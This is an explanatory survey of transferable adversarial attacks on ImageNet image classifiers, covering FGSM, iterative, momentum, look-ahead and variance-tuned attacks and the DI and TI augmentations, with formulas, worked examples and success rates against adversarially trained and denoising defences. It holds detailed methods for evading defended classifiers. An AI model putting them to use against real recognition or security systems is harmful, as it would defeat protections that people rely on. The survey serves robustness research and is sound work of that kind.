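# Momentum, input-diversity and translation-invariant attacks for transferable adversarial examples

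## What is a transfer attack, and why did stronger attacks transfer worse?

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. The list has a thousand categories in ImageNet, the photograph collection used in nearly all the work described here. The alteration can be tiny. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph by shifting the pixel values by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image file can record.

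An image altered to fool one network often fools others too, even networks with a different design or different training data. Researchers call this transferability, and a transfer attack relies on it. The attacker computes the alteration on a surrogate model, whose weights they have, and then presents the altered image to a victim model, whose weights they have never seen. The attack is therefore white-box on the surrogate but black-box on the victim.

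*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts other black-box attacks by what the attacker gets back from the victim. Score-based attacks use the victim's output scores, and decision-based attacks use only its final label. Both work by trial and error, and *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) points out that they usually need a large number of queries, which makes them impractical against many real systems. An operator can also limit queries or notice an unusual series of them. A transfer attack sends no queries, so the operator has nothing to notice before the finished image arrives, but the attacker gets no feedback on whether the image will succeed.

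The attacks covered here are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label. This is much harder to transfer to another model, so Wang and colleagues allow targeted attacks 300 steps, compared with ten for untargeted ones.

### One step or ten

The attacker measures how wrong the classifier is with a loss, J(x, y), for an image x with true label y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to y. It is about 0.1 when the classifier gives the right label a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 when it gives 1%. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The perturbation bound, epsilon (ε), limits how far any pixel value may move. Most papers set epsilon at 16 on the 0 to 255 scale,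 or about 6% of the range.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest way of doing this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The gradient ∇ₓJ contains one number for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each number and moves that pixel value by the full epsilon in that direction.

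The reasoning comes from linear models. If a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results, the most damaging change within the bound shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The output then changes by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Each shift is small, but the effects add up over the 268,203 inputs of a 299×299 colour image. For a deep network, this single step only approximates the best attack, and the approximation is good only if the loss rises roughly linearly from the clean image to the edge of the bound.

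The iterative version, I-FGSM, does not trust the straight line for so long. It takes T small steps and computes a fresh gradient before each one:

$$x_0^{adv} = x, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y))\}$$

Here α is the step size, commonly ε/T, and Clip pulls back any pixel value that has strayed more than epsilon from the original.

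Suppose a pixel has a value of 120 and epsilon is 16, so an attack can change it to anything between 104 and 136. Suppose also that the gradient at this pixel is +0.003. FGSM and I-FGSM use only the gradient's sign, so a gradient of +3 would give the same first step. FGSM sets the pixel to 136 and stops. I-FGSM, with ten steps of 1.6, sets it to 121.6, updates all the other pixels in the same way, and computes the gradient again on the new image. If the sign stays positive through all ten steps, the pixel also finishes at 136. If it turns negative after the seventh, the pixel goes up seven times and down three, and finishes at 126.4.

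### The trade-off

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, made adversarial images on a surrogate model, Google's Inception-v3 image classifier, and tested them on a victim model, its successor Inception-v4. FGSM, which took one step, fooled the surrogate 72.3% of the time and the victim 28.2%. I-FGSM, which took ten steps and corrected its direction along the way, fooled the surrogate every time but the victim only 22.8% of the time.

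Dong and colleagues tested twelve pairings of undefended surrogate and victim models, and FGSM transferred better than the iterative attack in ten. The two exceptions both had Inception-v3 as the victim, with Inception-v4 or the related Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already found the effect in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, using two copies of Inception-v3 trained from different random starting points. Among images that fooled the first copy, 56% of the FGSM images also fooled the second, against 46% of the iterative ones. Counting all the images, including those that failed on the first copy, nearly removes the gap; the error rates are then 52% and 51%. Kurakin and colleagues suggested in passing that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of one network, but did not study the idea.

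Dong and colleagues built on that idea, arguing that FGSM underfits the surrogate while I-FGSM overfits it. The loss is not really linear over a distance of 16, so FGSM's single step ends at a mediocre point. I-FGSM greedily follows whatever direction raises the surrogate's loss at each step, and it ends at a peak that other networks don't share. Adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn similar boundaries between categories around a given image. But the boundaries are not identical, and a greedy search is good at finding the small regions where the surrogate errs and other networks do not.

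The underfitting half of this account has good independent support. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared the perturbations that single-step and multi-step attacks produce on an ordinary Inception-v3. Their average cosine similarity was only 0.13, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, so the straight-line assumption is especially poor in the direction where FGSM relies on it. That result also counts against the theory that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear, though FGSM can still be a useful attack if the theory is wrong.

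The main evidence for overfitting comes from Dong and colleagues, who varied the number of I-FGSM steps from one to ten. Success on the unseen models declined gradually as the number of steps increased, as one would expect if each further step fits the image more closely to the surrogate.

But other explanations also fit the curve. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) confirms that one step transfers better than four or more, but assumes instead that directions found close to the clean image transfer better than those found far from it. FGSM takes its only gradient at the clean image, while ten-step I-FGSM takes nine of its ten gradients elsewhere. If so, the attacker should take large steps early and small ones late.

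The overall size of the perturbation may also matter. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full 16, whereas I-FGSM leaves many pixels short of the bound, like the one above that finished at 126.4. Dong and colleagues suggest that a larger overall perturbation might help transfer, but they are explaining their own momentum method, not why FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM. Overfitting is still a reasonable explanation for the trade-off, but a falling curve alone is not enough to establish it.

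### The image as the thing being trained

In machine learning, a model overfits when it does well on its training data and badly on new data. Dong and colleagues proposed applying this idea to attacks, and *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) spelled out the comparison. The optimiser adjusts pixel values in an attack, as it adjusts weights in training. The surrogate corresponds to the training data, the victim to the test data, and transferability to generalisation, which is a trained model's ability to handle new data. In these terms, I-FGSM overfit the surrogate, scoring 100% on it and 22.8% on the victim.

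The analogy with training also suggests two remedies for poor transfer. One is a better optimiser, which led to attacks that carry momentum from one step to the next. The other is data augmentation, in which a training program crops, flips or resizes its photographs so that the network cannot memorise them. For an attacker, the training data is a model, so augmentation means varying the model. Transforming the image before the surrogate processes it does this with little extra computation, since a network with a resizing step in front of it is in effect a slightly different network. Attacking several surrogates at once also works, but takes more computation. When Dong and colleagues did that with three models, I-FGSM overtook FGSM on the model they had held out. This is some of the best evidence for the analogy, because taking many steps stopped being a handicap once there was more training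 data.

The analogy with generalisation is imperfect, because ordinary generalisation depends on the training and test data coming from the same source. An attacker with one surrogate has the equivalent of a single training example, and the victim may be a similar network or one of a different design behind a filter that cleans its input. Learning theory doesn't guarantee that an image will transfer between networks that different. The analogy is a good source of ideas for attacks, but each idea has to be tested experimentally.

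### The usual test bed

Those experiments mostly share one set-up. The attacker alters 1,000 ImageNet images. Dong and colleagues drew theirs at random from the validation set and kept only images that the models labelled correctly before the attack, so that any error afterwards could be attributed to it. Other papers use 1,000 images from a competition between attacks and defences at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. The surrogates are Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and a ResNet with 101 or 152 layers, and each is also a victim for images made on the others.

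Three further victims are ensemble adversarially trained models, two based on Inception-v3 and one on Inception-ResNet-v2. Plain adversarial training mixes adversarial images into a network's training data. Tramèr and colleagues found that when those images come from single-step attacks on the network itself, training can settle on weights whose gradients mislead such attacks without making the network robust. Their adversarially trained Inception-v3 mislabelled 26.6% of single-step images computed on its own weights, but 36.3% of those computed on an undefended Inception-v4. Ensemble adversarial training therefore adds images made on other, fixed networks, because the new network's weights cannot affect the strength of those images. Its designers specifically aimed to resist transfer attacks, so these three models are a demanding test.

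The remaining defences clean or change the image before classifying it. The 2019 study by Dong and colleagues used five, alongside the three trained models:

- The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), which won the defence contest at NIPS 2017, is a network that removes the perturbation.
- Random resizing and padding (R&P), the runner-up, changes the image's size at random and surrounds it with a random border of zeros.
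- JPEG compression discards fine detail, and part of the perturbation with it.
- Total variance minimisation (TVM) rebuilds the image with less variation between neighbouring pixels.
- NIPS-r3 is the entry that came third in the same contest.

Lin and colleagues added two compression-based defences (feature distillation and ComDefend) and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer.

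Results are not interchangeable even when papers share a test bed. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used 5,000 images, an epsilon of 15, a step size of 1 and a rule that gives 18 or 19 steps. The table lists its results for the two basic attacks alongside those from Dong and colleagues and from the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which uses a newer surrogate.

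| Study | Surrogate and victim | Epsilon | I-FGSM steps | FGSM success on surrogate / victim (%) | I-FGSM success on surrogate / victim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Inception-v3, Inception-v4 | 16 | 10 | 72.3 / 28.2 | 100.0 / 22.8 |
| Xie and colleagues | Inception-v3, Inception-v4 | 15 | 18 or 19 | 64.6 / 23.5 | 99.9 / 14.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50, Inception-v3 | 16 | 10 | 49.2 / 32.8 | 99.6 / 17.7 |

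FGSM transfers better in every row, so the trade-off holds when the settings and the surrogate change. The success rates themselves vary between papers. For the same surrogate and victim, I-FGSM succeeds 22.8% of the time in one paper and 14.8% in another. That eight-point difference is larger than the 5.4-point gap between FGSM and I-FGSM that prompted the question.

Step settings can change which attack looks better. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) reports that large steps do better against undefended models and small steps against defended ones. Printed settings are not always reliable. Lin and colleagues give 16 steps of size 1.6, although their formula, epsilon divided by the number of steps, would make the step size 1. Wang and colleagues add that several studies test images without first saving them to a file, so pixels can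 have values such as 126.4, which ordinary image formats cannot store. A gain of a few points is weak evidence that one attack is better unless both ran in the same experiment.

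## How do momentum, look-ahead and variance tuning change each step?

I-FGSM chooses the direction of each step using only the gradient at the current image. MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM also move each pixel value up or down by a fixed amount per step, but they add in the gradients from earlier steps when choosing the direction. NI-FGSM also computes each new gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current image, and VMI-FGSM corrects each new gradient using gradients from randomly altered copies of the image.

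### Momentum

Boris Polyak proposed momentum in 1964 as a way to speed up optimisation. In MI-FGSM, Dong and colleagues applied it to attacks by keeping a running total of gradients, g, which starts at zero:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over to each step. With μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM, and with μ = 1 the total is a plain sum. The L1 norm in the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and dividing by it puts every gradient on the same scale. I-FGSM doesn't need this step because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry. In a running total, a large gradient would outweigh the small ones, and gradients of the cross-entropy loss tend to grow as the surrogate assigns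 less probability to the correct label.

This example uses a two-pixel image, a step size of 1.6 and μ = 1. The three gradients are (0.7, 0.3), (0.8, −0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), each already with an L1 norm of 1.

| Step | Gradient | I-FGSM: total change so far | MI-FGSM: running total g | MI-FGSM: total change so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (+1.6, +1.6) | (0.7, 0.3) | (+1.6, +1.6) |
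| 2 | (0.8, −0.2) | (+3.2, 0) | (1.5, 0.1) | (+3.2, +3.2) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+4.8, +1.6) | (2.1, 0.5) | (+4.8, +4.8) |

The first pixel ends at the same value under both attacks. The second ends at +1.6 under I-FGSM and +4.8 under MI-FGSM, because one weak negative gradient does not make MI-FGSM's running total negative. In a real attack, the third gradients would differ between the two methods, since their images differ after the second step. With μ = 0.5, the old total would count for less, so the second pixel's total would fall to −0.05 at step two and the pixel would finish at +1.6.

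Dong and colleagues tried decay factors from 0 to 2 and found that success on each unseen model peaked at around 1.0. Larger values may do worse because they give early gradients too much weight. At μ = 2, the first gradient has a weight of 512 in the tenth step's total, while the other nine have a combined weight of 511. The attack therefore largely repeats its first step, which is close to what FGSM does.

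With μ = 1, momentum raised the success rate of Inception-v3 examples against Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, while success on the surrogate stayed at 100%. Momentum at least doubled I-FGSM's success in ten of the twelve pairings of undefended models and beat FGSM in all twelve, so an attacker no longer had to choose between fooling the surrogate and fooling the victim. Ensemble adversarially trained victims remained hard to fool, with success against the Inception-ResNet-v2 version rising only from 4.1% to 7.8%.

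### Steadier steps or a larger perturbation?

Dong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gain. The main one is that momentum steadies the update direction, which carries the image past small regions where only the surrogate misclassifies it. They measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations while attacking Inception-v3, averaged over 1,000 images, and found it higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. But a higher similarity is almost guaranteed, since two successive running totals share every gradient except the newest. The test confirms that momentum steadies the steps, but it doesn't show whether this steadiness makes the images transfer.

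Steadiness alone can't explain good transfer. If an attack takes ten small steps that all reuse the signs of the first gradient, the cosine similarity between steps is 1, but the attack produces the same adversarial example as FGSM, which transfers much less well than MI-FGSM.

The other explanation is that the perturbation is larger. Steps in similar directions cancel less, so the perturbation has a larger L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes). Some later measurements fit this. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, attacked a ResNet-34 surrogate with epsilon at 8 and measured distortion by the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the statistics of the altered images with those of the originals. I-FGSM scored 11.7 on distortion and fooled Inception-v3 20.6% of the time, while MI-FGSM scored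 30.3 and succeeded 36.8% of the time. All the attacks obeyed the same bound, but those that transferred better generally distorted the images more.

The pattern has exceptions. RAP distorted the images more than PGN did (68.0 against 56.4) but fooled Inception-v3 less often (50.3% against 59.5%). FGSM is again an exception, since it uses nearly all of the bound. Comparing attacks whose final perturbations have the same L2 norm would better test how much size matters.

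I think averaging is a more plausible explanation than either. FGSM and I-FGSM base each step on one gradient, whereas MI-FGSM combines the gradients from every step so far. A direction that raises the loss at several of these intermediate images is less likely to depend on a quirk of the surrogate at one of them.

Momentum's protection against overfitting also has limits. Dong and colleagues found that MI-FGSM's success on unseen models stayed high up to ten steps. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested up to twenty, with ResNet-50 as surrogate and Inception-v3 as victim. I-FGSM's success rate peaked at 37.1% with two steps and fell to 15.5% with twenty, and MI-FGSM's also declined. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Direction Tuning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found the same decline with more, smaller steps, and attributes it to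 the image moving back and forth instead of making progress.

### Look-ahead

Yurii Nesterov's 1983 refinement of momentum starts from the observation that the running total is about to move the image anyway. It therefore computes the next gradient at roughly the place where the momentum would take the image. NI-FGSM, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this by replacing the current image in the gradient calculation with a look-ahead point:

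$$x_t^{nes} = x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mu \cdot g_t$$

The rest of MI-FGSM stays the same. If the momentum would carry the image too far, the gradient at the look-ahead point can correct the step before the attack takes it.

As printed, however, the formula produces almost no look-ahead. Each gradient has an L1 norm of 1 after the division, spread over 268,203 values. Even if all nine earlier gradients agree, the running total before the tenth step averages 9/268,203 per value. With a step size of 1.6, the average look-ahead jump is about 0.00005 grey levels, while the actual step that follows is 1.6.

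The open-source attack library Torchattacks divides the gradient by the mean of its absolute values instead of their sum, both in code it describes as modified from the repository of Lin and colleagues and in its version of plain NI-FGSM. The change makes no difference to MI-FGSM, because multiplying the running total by a constant doesn't change its signs. In NI-FGSM, it makes the jump 268,203 times larger. The average jump is then 1.6 grey levels before the second step and can reach 14.4 before the tenth, so the look-ahead point may be much further away than the next step will go.

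Code adapted from a repository may differ from the original, so this doesn't prove that Lin and colleagues divided by the mean in their own experiments. But a jump of almost zero would make NI-FGSM nearly identical to MI-FGSM, which is hard to reconcile with the published results. In *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, Wang and He (2021) report that adversarial examples crafted on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 51.7% of the time with NI-FGSM and 43.6% with MI-FGSM.

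In those runs, look-ahead (NI-FGSM) helped in eleven of twelve pairings of undefended models, by up to about eight percentage points. Against ensemble adversarially trained victims, it did slightly worse than MI-FGSM in nine of twelve pairings. The gain was also smaller in Tao and colleagues' 2025 experiments with ResNet-34, where NI-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 38.1% of the time and MI-FGSM 36.8%. Nesterov's method is known for reaching an optimum faster, but MI-FGSM already fools the surrogate nearly every time, so there is no strong theoretical reason to expect the extra speed to improve transfer.

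### Variance tuning

MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM take gradients only along the path of the attack. VMI-FGSM, which Wang and He introduced, also samples the surroundings. At each image it draws N random neighbours, computes the gradient at each, and compares their average with the gradient at the image itself:

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x + r_i, y) - \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

Each entry of the noise rᵢ is a random number between −βε and +βε, and the standard settings are N = 20 and β = 1.5. V is the correction that, added to the gradient at a point, gives the average gradient of its neighbourhood. Wang and He call V the gradient variance, but it isn't a statistical variance, because nothing in it is squared and its entries can be negative.

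Adding the correction at the point where the attack computed it would give exactly that average, because the two copies of ∇J(x, y) cancel. The published algorithm instead uses the correction from the previous step. Starting with v₀ = 0, it goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image and add the stored correction vₜ.
2. Divide the result by its L1 norm and add it to the running total, as in MI-FGSM.
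3. Draw 20 neighbours of the current image, compute V(xₜ), and store it as vₜ₊₁ for the next step.
4. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of the running total's sign.

The first step is therefore an ordinary MI-FGSM step. From the second onwards, the quantity that enters the running total (before division) is:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x_{t-1}^{adv} + r_i, y)}_{\text{neighbourhood average, one step ago}} + \underbrace{\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y) - \nabla_x J(x_{t-1}^{adv}, y)}_{\text{change in the gradient since then}}$$

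Wang and He drew on variance-reduction methods for training networks, such as SVRG, which also adjust the current gradient with an average from an earlier point. The delay has little effect unless the gradient changes a lot in one step, in which case the second term puts back some of the noise that the averaging removed. Wang and He varied β and N but did not compare this version with a plain neighbourhood average, so their experiments don't show whether the delay helps.

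With epsilon at 16 and β at 1.5, a neighbour's pixel values can differ from the current image's by up to 24 grey levels. This can exceed the perturbation bound because the bound applies only to the finished image, and the attacker uses the neighbours only to compute gradients. A β of 0.2, or about three grey levels, already improved transfer noticeably. Success on undefended victims peaked at a β of 1.5, while success on adversarially trained victims was still rising there. Success also rose steeply as the number of neighbours, N, increased to 20, and only slowly after that. Wang and He chose 20 because each neighbour needs its own gradient.

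With adversarial examples crafted on Inception-v3, variance tuning raised MI-FGSM's success rate on Inception-v4 from 43.6% to 71.7%. On the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, where look-ahead alone had not helped, variance tuning raised the rate from 6.2% to 17.5%, a much larger proportional gain. Adding look-ahead to variance tuning brought the rates to 76.5% and 18.8%.

VMI-FGSM also handles many small steps better. When Yang and colleagues shrank the step size, VMI-FGSM's success rate rose slightly and then stayed roughly level, while those of MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM fell. Like VMI-FGSM, their own method averages gradients to choose a direction. It takes several small trial steps, then uses the average of their gradients for one large step.

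### Is the sign step a weakness?

All these attacks gather more information about the gradient and then discard its size at the last moment. The 2025 paper by Tao and colleagues examines that choice by rewriting the sign of a number as the number divided by its own absolute value. For pixel i, the I-FGSM step becomes:

$$\alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i) = \frac{\alpha}{|g_i|} \cdot g_i$$

I-FGSM is equivalent to gradient ascent with a separate step size for each pixel, α/|gᵢ|, which grows as the gradient shrinks. Near a peak the gradient approaches zero, so I-FGSM scales it up most where ordinary gradient ascent would slow down. The image can then jump back and forth across the peak without settling. Earlier work had shown that sign-based methods can fail to converge even on simple convex problems.

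Tao and colleagues replaced the sign with adaptive scaling, which divides each pixel's running total by the square root of a moving average of its past squares. They tested this on several attacks, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate, Inception-v3 as the victim and epsilon set to 8.

| Attack | Success with the sign step (%) | Success with adaptive scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 20.6 | 21.4 |
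| MI-FGSM | 36.8 | 38.4 |
| NI-FGSM | 38.1 | 39.6 |
| VMI-FGSM | 48.4 | 49.0 |

Replacing the sign step with adaptive scaling helps in every row, but by less than two points. For I-FGSM, which has no running total, the scaling used past gradients. In the same experiment, momentum adds 16 points to I-FGSM, and neighbourhood sampling adds nearly 12 more. If the sign step were the main obstacle to transfer, removing it should have made a larger difference. Dong and colleagues had also found that momentum greatly improves transfer in a version of the attack that limits the L2 norm and has no sign step, so momentum must do more than correct the errors that the sign step introduces.

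*The Power of Decaying Steps* gets a larger improvement from the same diagnosis. Tao and colleagues let each pixel's scaling factor shrink from step to step but never grow. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, this raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 36.3% to 41.3% on Inception-v3 and from 59.4% to 67.2% on the older VGG-16. It added less than a percentage point on two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The improvement is consistent with the argument for shrinking steps in *Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*. However, the new attack also used a base step size two to four times the usual one, chosen by a search, so the shrinking may not account for all of the gain.

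Both papers prove that their attacks converge, but the proofs assume that the surrogate's loss is concave within the perturbation bound. A concave function has no poor local peaks, and escaping such peaks is the usual reason for using momentum. The proofs also concern only the surrogate's loss. If I-FGSM transfers badly because it fits the surrogate too closely, reaching the surrogate's highest loss does not guarantee better transfer.

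### Do flat regions of the loss explain transfer?

Neighbourhood averaging suggests a geometric explanation of overfitting. The average of the gradients around an image is also the gradient of the average loss around it, so an attack that follows it climbs a smoothed version of the loss surface, in which narrow peaks shrink and broad ones largely remain. If the victim's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly shifted, an image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's surface may have a low loss on the victim, while an image on a broad, flat peak should keep a high one.

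*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) compared nine attacks, including MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM, by how much the surrogate's loss varied around their finished images. The rank correlation between that variation and transfer was −0.92 on ResNet-50 and −1 on Inception-v3, so on Inception-v3 the less the loss varied, the better the attack transferred. Attacks designed to find regions where the loss is flat also do well. PGN, which penalises large gradients around the image, reached 59.5% in the ResNet-34 experiments above, compared with 48.4% for VMI-FGSM.

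Nine attacks are a small sample, though, and several of them were built to seek flatness. Those attacks also tend to average more gradients, which could be causing both the flatness and the transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced PGN, reports experimental support for a link between flatness and transfer but acknowledges that there was no theory to explain it.

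*Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that its add-on reduced loss variation, a measure of flatness, and improved transfer for each attack it was applied to. But it warns against comparing loss variation between attacks, because some reach a much higher loss, which has more room to vary. An attack can therefore transfer very well and still look less flat than a weaker one.

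Flatness alone is also not enough. A clean photograph that the surrogate labels very confidently may sit in a very flat region, but the loss there is close to zero and the image is not adversarial. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) argues that an attack has to keep the loss both high and flat, which is difficult. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) adds that an image can overfit the surrogate even in a region that appears flat, and recommends checking how both the loss and the gradient change nearby.

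*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives an early theoretical result in which flatness on the surrogate improves transfer, provided that the difference between surrogate and victim is controlled. The title refers to minima because the paper counts the attacker's failures, which are fewest where the classifier's loss is highest. The condition matters in practice because a broad peak in the surrogate's loss protects the attacker against small differences in the victim, but a very different victim may have no peak there.

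## What is gained by resizing, shifting or scaling the image?

The analogy with training also suggested data augmentation. DI, TI and SI augment the surrogate's input image. DI resizes it, TI shifts it and SI divides its pixel values. They don't change the update rule, so an attacker can add any of them to I-FGSM, MI-FGSM or the other attacks above.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues introduced DI-FGSM, which transforms the image at each step with probability p:

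1. Choose a whole number r at random from 299 to 329, and resize the 299×299 image to r×r.
2. Place the result at a random position in a 330×330 frame, and fill the rest of the frame with zeros.

Otherwise the surrogate gets the image as it is. If T(x; p) stands for this random procedure, the update is:

$$x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(T(x_t^{adv}; p), y))\}$$

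The attack backpropagates through the padding and resizing, so the gradient has one value for each original pixel value, and the finished image is still 299×299. Resizing enlarges the image by about 10% at most, but there are 11,439 combinations of size and position, so an attack of 18 or 19 steps rarely repeats one.

With Inception-v3 as surrogate and Inception-v4 as victim, DI raised I-FGSM's success rate from 14.8% to 35.5%. Momentum alone raised it to 36.6%, and the two together raised it to 63.9%. The joint gain of 49.1 points is larger than the 42.5-point sum of the separate gains. Success on the surrogate was 99.9% in all four cases. DI helped much less against adversarially trained victims. Against the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, it raised I-FGSM's success rate from 1.5% to 2.8%, still below FGSM's 3.6%.

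DI resembles an older technique, expectation over transformation (EOT), which aims to make adversarial examples survive changes such as rotation in the physical world. EOT averages gradients over many transformations at each step, whereas DI uses only one transformation. Xie and colleagues say that EOT is mainly for white-box attacks and does not address overfitting.

DI and EOT differ less computationally than they seem to. The gradient from one random transformation is a noisy estimate of the average that EOT computes, and momentum combines these estimates over successive steps. This may be why DI and momentum work so well together, since I-FGSM takes the sign of each noisy gradient separately.

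Xie and colleagues varied p, the probability of transforming the image at each step, from 0 to 1 while attacking six networks at once and testing on a seventh. As p increased, success rose on the seventh network and fell on the six surrogates. When p is 1, the attack never computes a gradient on the untransformed image, which is the one used to measure white-box success. A small p brought much of the black-box gain and lowered white-box success only slightly. Xie and colleagues recommend setting p to 1 when the victim is unlike any known network.

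In the same set-up, success on the seventh network kept rising as the number of steps went from 15 to 31, except that DI with momentum did not improve further against adversarially trained victims. This gives some support to the overfitting explanation, because plain I-FGSM transfers worse with more steps. However, attacking six networks also reduces overfitting, so the result can't be attributed to DI alone.

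Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, give a more direct comparison, from a contest between attacks and defences. They ran targeted attacks on a group of surrogates with epsilon at 32 and tested the images on NASNet, an undefended network outside the group. The momentum attack produced the chosen label only 0.52% of the time, even after 1,000 steps. With random resizing and padding at every step, success was 0.86% after ten steps, 42.5% after 100 and 71.5% after 1,000. The extra steps helped only with the transformations. But with the transformations, ten steps were too few even for the surrogates, and success on an adversarially trained one fell from 87.4% to 17.9%.

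Xie and colleagues suggest that an image that stays adversarial under small transformations lies well within a region that other networks also misclassify, rather than at its edge. They did not test this hypothesis. They also tried rotation and flipping, but found that attacks using resizing with padding transferred best.

### Shifting the image by blurring the gradient

TI-FGSM, from the 2019 paper by Dong and colleagues, aims at defended victims. Its starting point is a set of attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's decision. The maps of three undefended networks looked alike, while those of four defended models differed from them. Dong and colleagues concluded that ordinary attacks fit the perturbation too closely to the regions that matter to the surrogate. Their remedy was to look for one perturbation that works on many shifted copies of the image:

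$$\max_{x^{adv}} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J(T_{ij}(x^{adv}), y)$$

Here Tᵢⱼ moves the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, with both running from −k to k. The weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1, and larger shifts usually get smaller weights. The chain rule gives the exact gradient:

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla J \text{ at } T_{ij}(x)\big)$$

That is, shift the image, compute the gradient, shift the gradient back, and average the results. With k = 7, this takes 225 gradients per step. To avoid the cost, Dong and colleagues assume that small shifts barely change the gradient, so that ∇J at Tᵢⱼ(x) is about the same as ∇J at x. The attack then needs only one gradient, which it shifts 225 ways and averages. This is the same as convolving the gradient with a 15×15 kernel W made of the weights:

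$$x_{t+1}^{adv} = x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(W * \nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y))$$

In practice, TI blurs the gradient by convolution instead of shifting the image. The convolution replaces each gradient value with a weighted average of that value and its neighbours. If three adjacent pixels have gradients of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, and the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, the middle value becomes 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.075 = 0.075. I-FGSM would have lowered that pixel, but TI raises it along with its neighbours.

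Dong and colleagues compared a uniform kernel, one whose weights fall off linearly, and a Gaussian. The uniform kernel generally did worst. When they combined TI with DI and attacked the denoising defence HGD, the success rate was 24.1% with the uniform kernel, 35.6% with the linear and 38.3% with the Gaussian. As they increased the kernel width from 1 to 21, success against defended models rose at first and levelled off after 15, so they adopted a 15×15 Gaussian.

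The paper's formula for that Gaussian sets the standard deviation σ to k/√3, which is inconsistent with its statement that the kernel's radius is 3σ. For k = 7, σ would be about 4.0 pixels and 3σ about 12, well past the kernel's edge. Public code for the attack uses σ = k/3, or 2.3 pixels, which puts the edge at 3σ, so the square root is probably a misprint. The printed formula gives a much flatter kernel, in which a pixel at the middle of an edge has 22% of the central weight instead of 1%.

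The table shows what DI and TI each add to MI-FGSM in experiments by Dong and colleagues that used Inception-v3 as the only surrogate. TI used the 15×15 kernel against defended victim models and a 7×7 kernel against undefended ones.

| Victim | MI-FGSM (%) | With DI (%) | With TI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 47.1 | 73.8 | 52.4 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 46.4 | 67.8 | 47.9 |
| VGG-16 | 50.3 | 62.5 | 63.4 |
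| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 9.5 | 13.0 | 25.8 |
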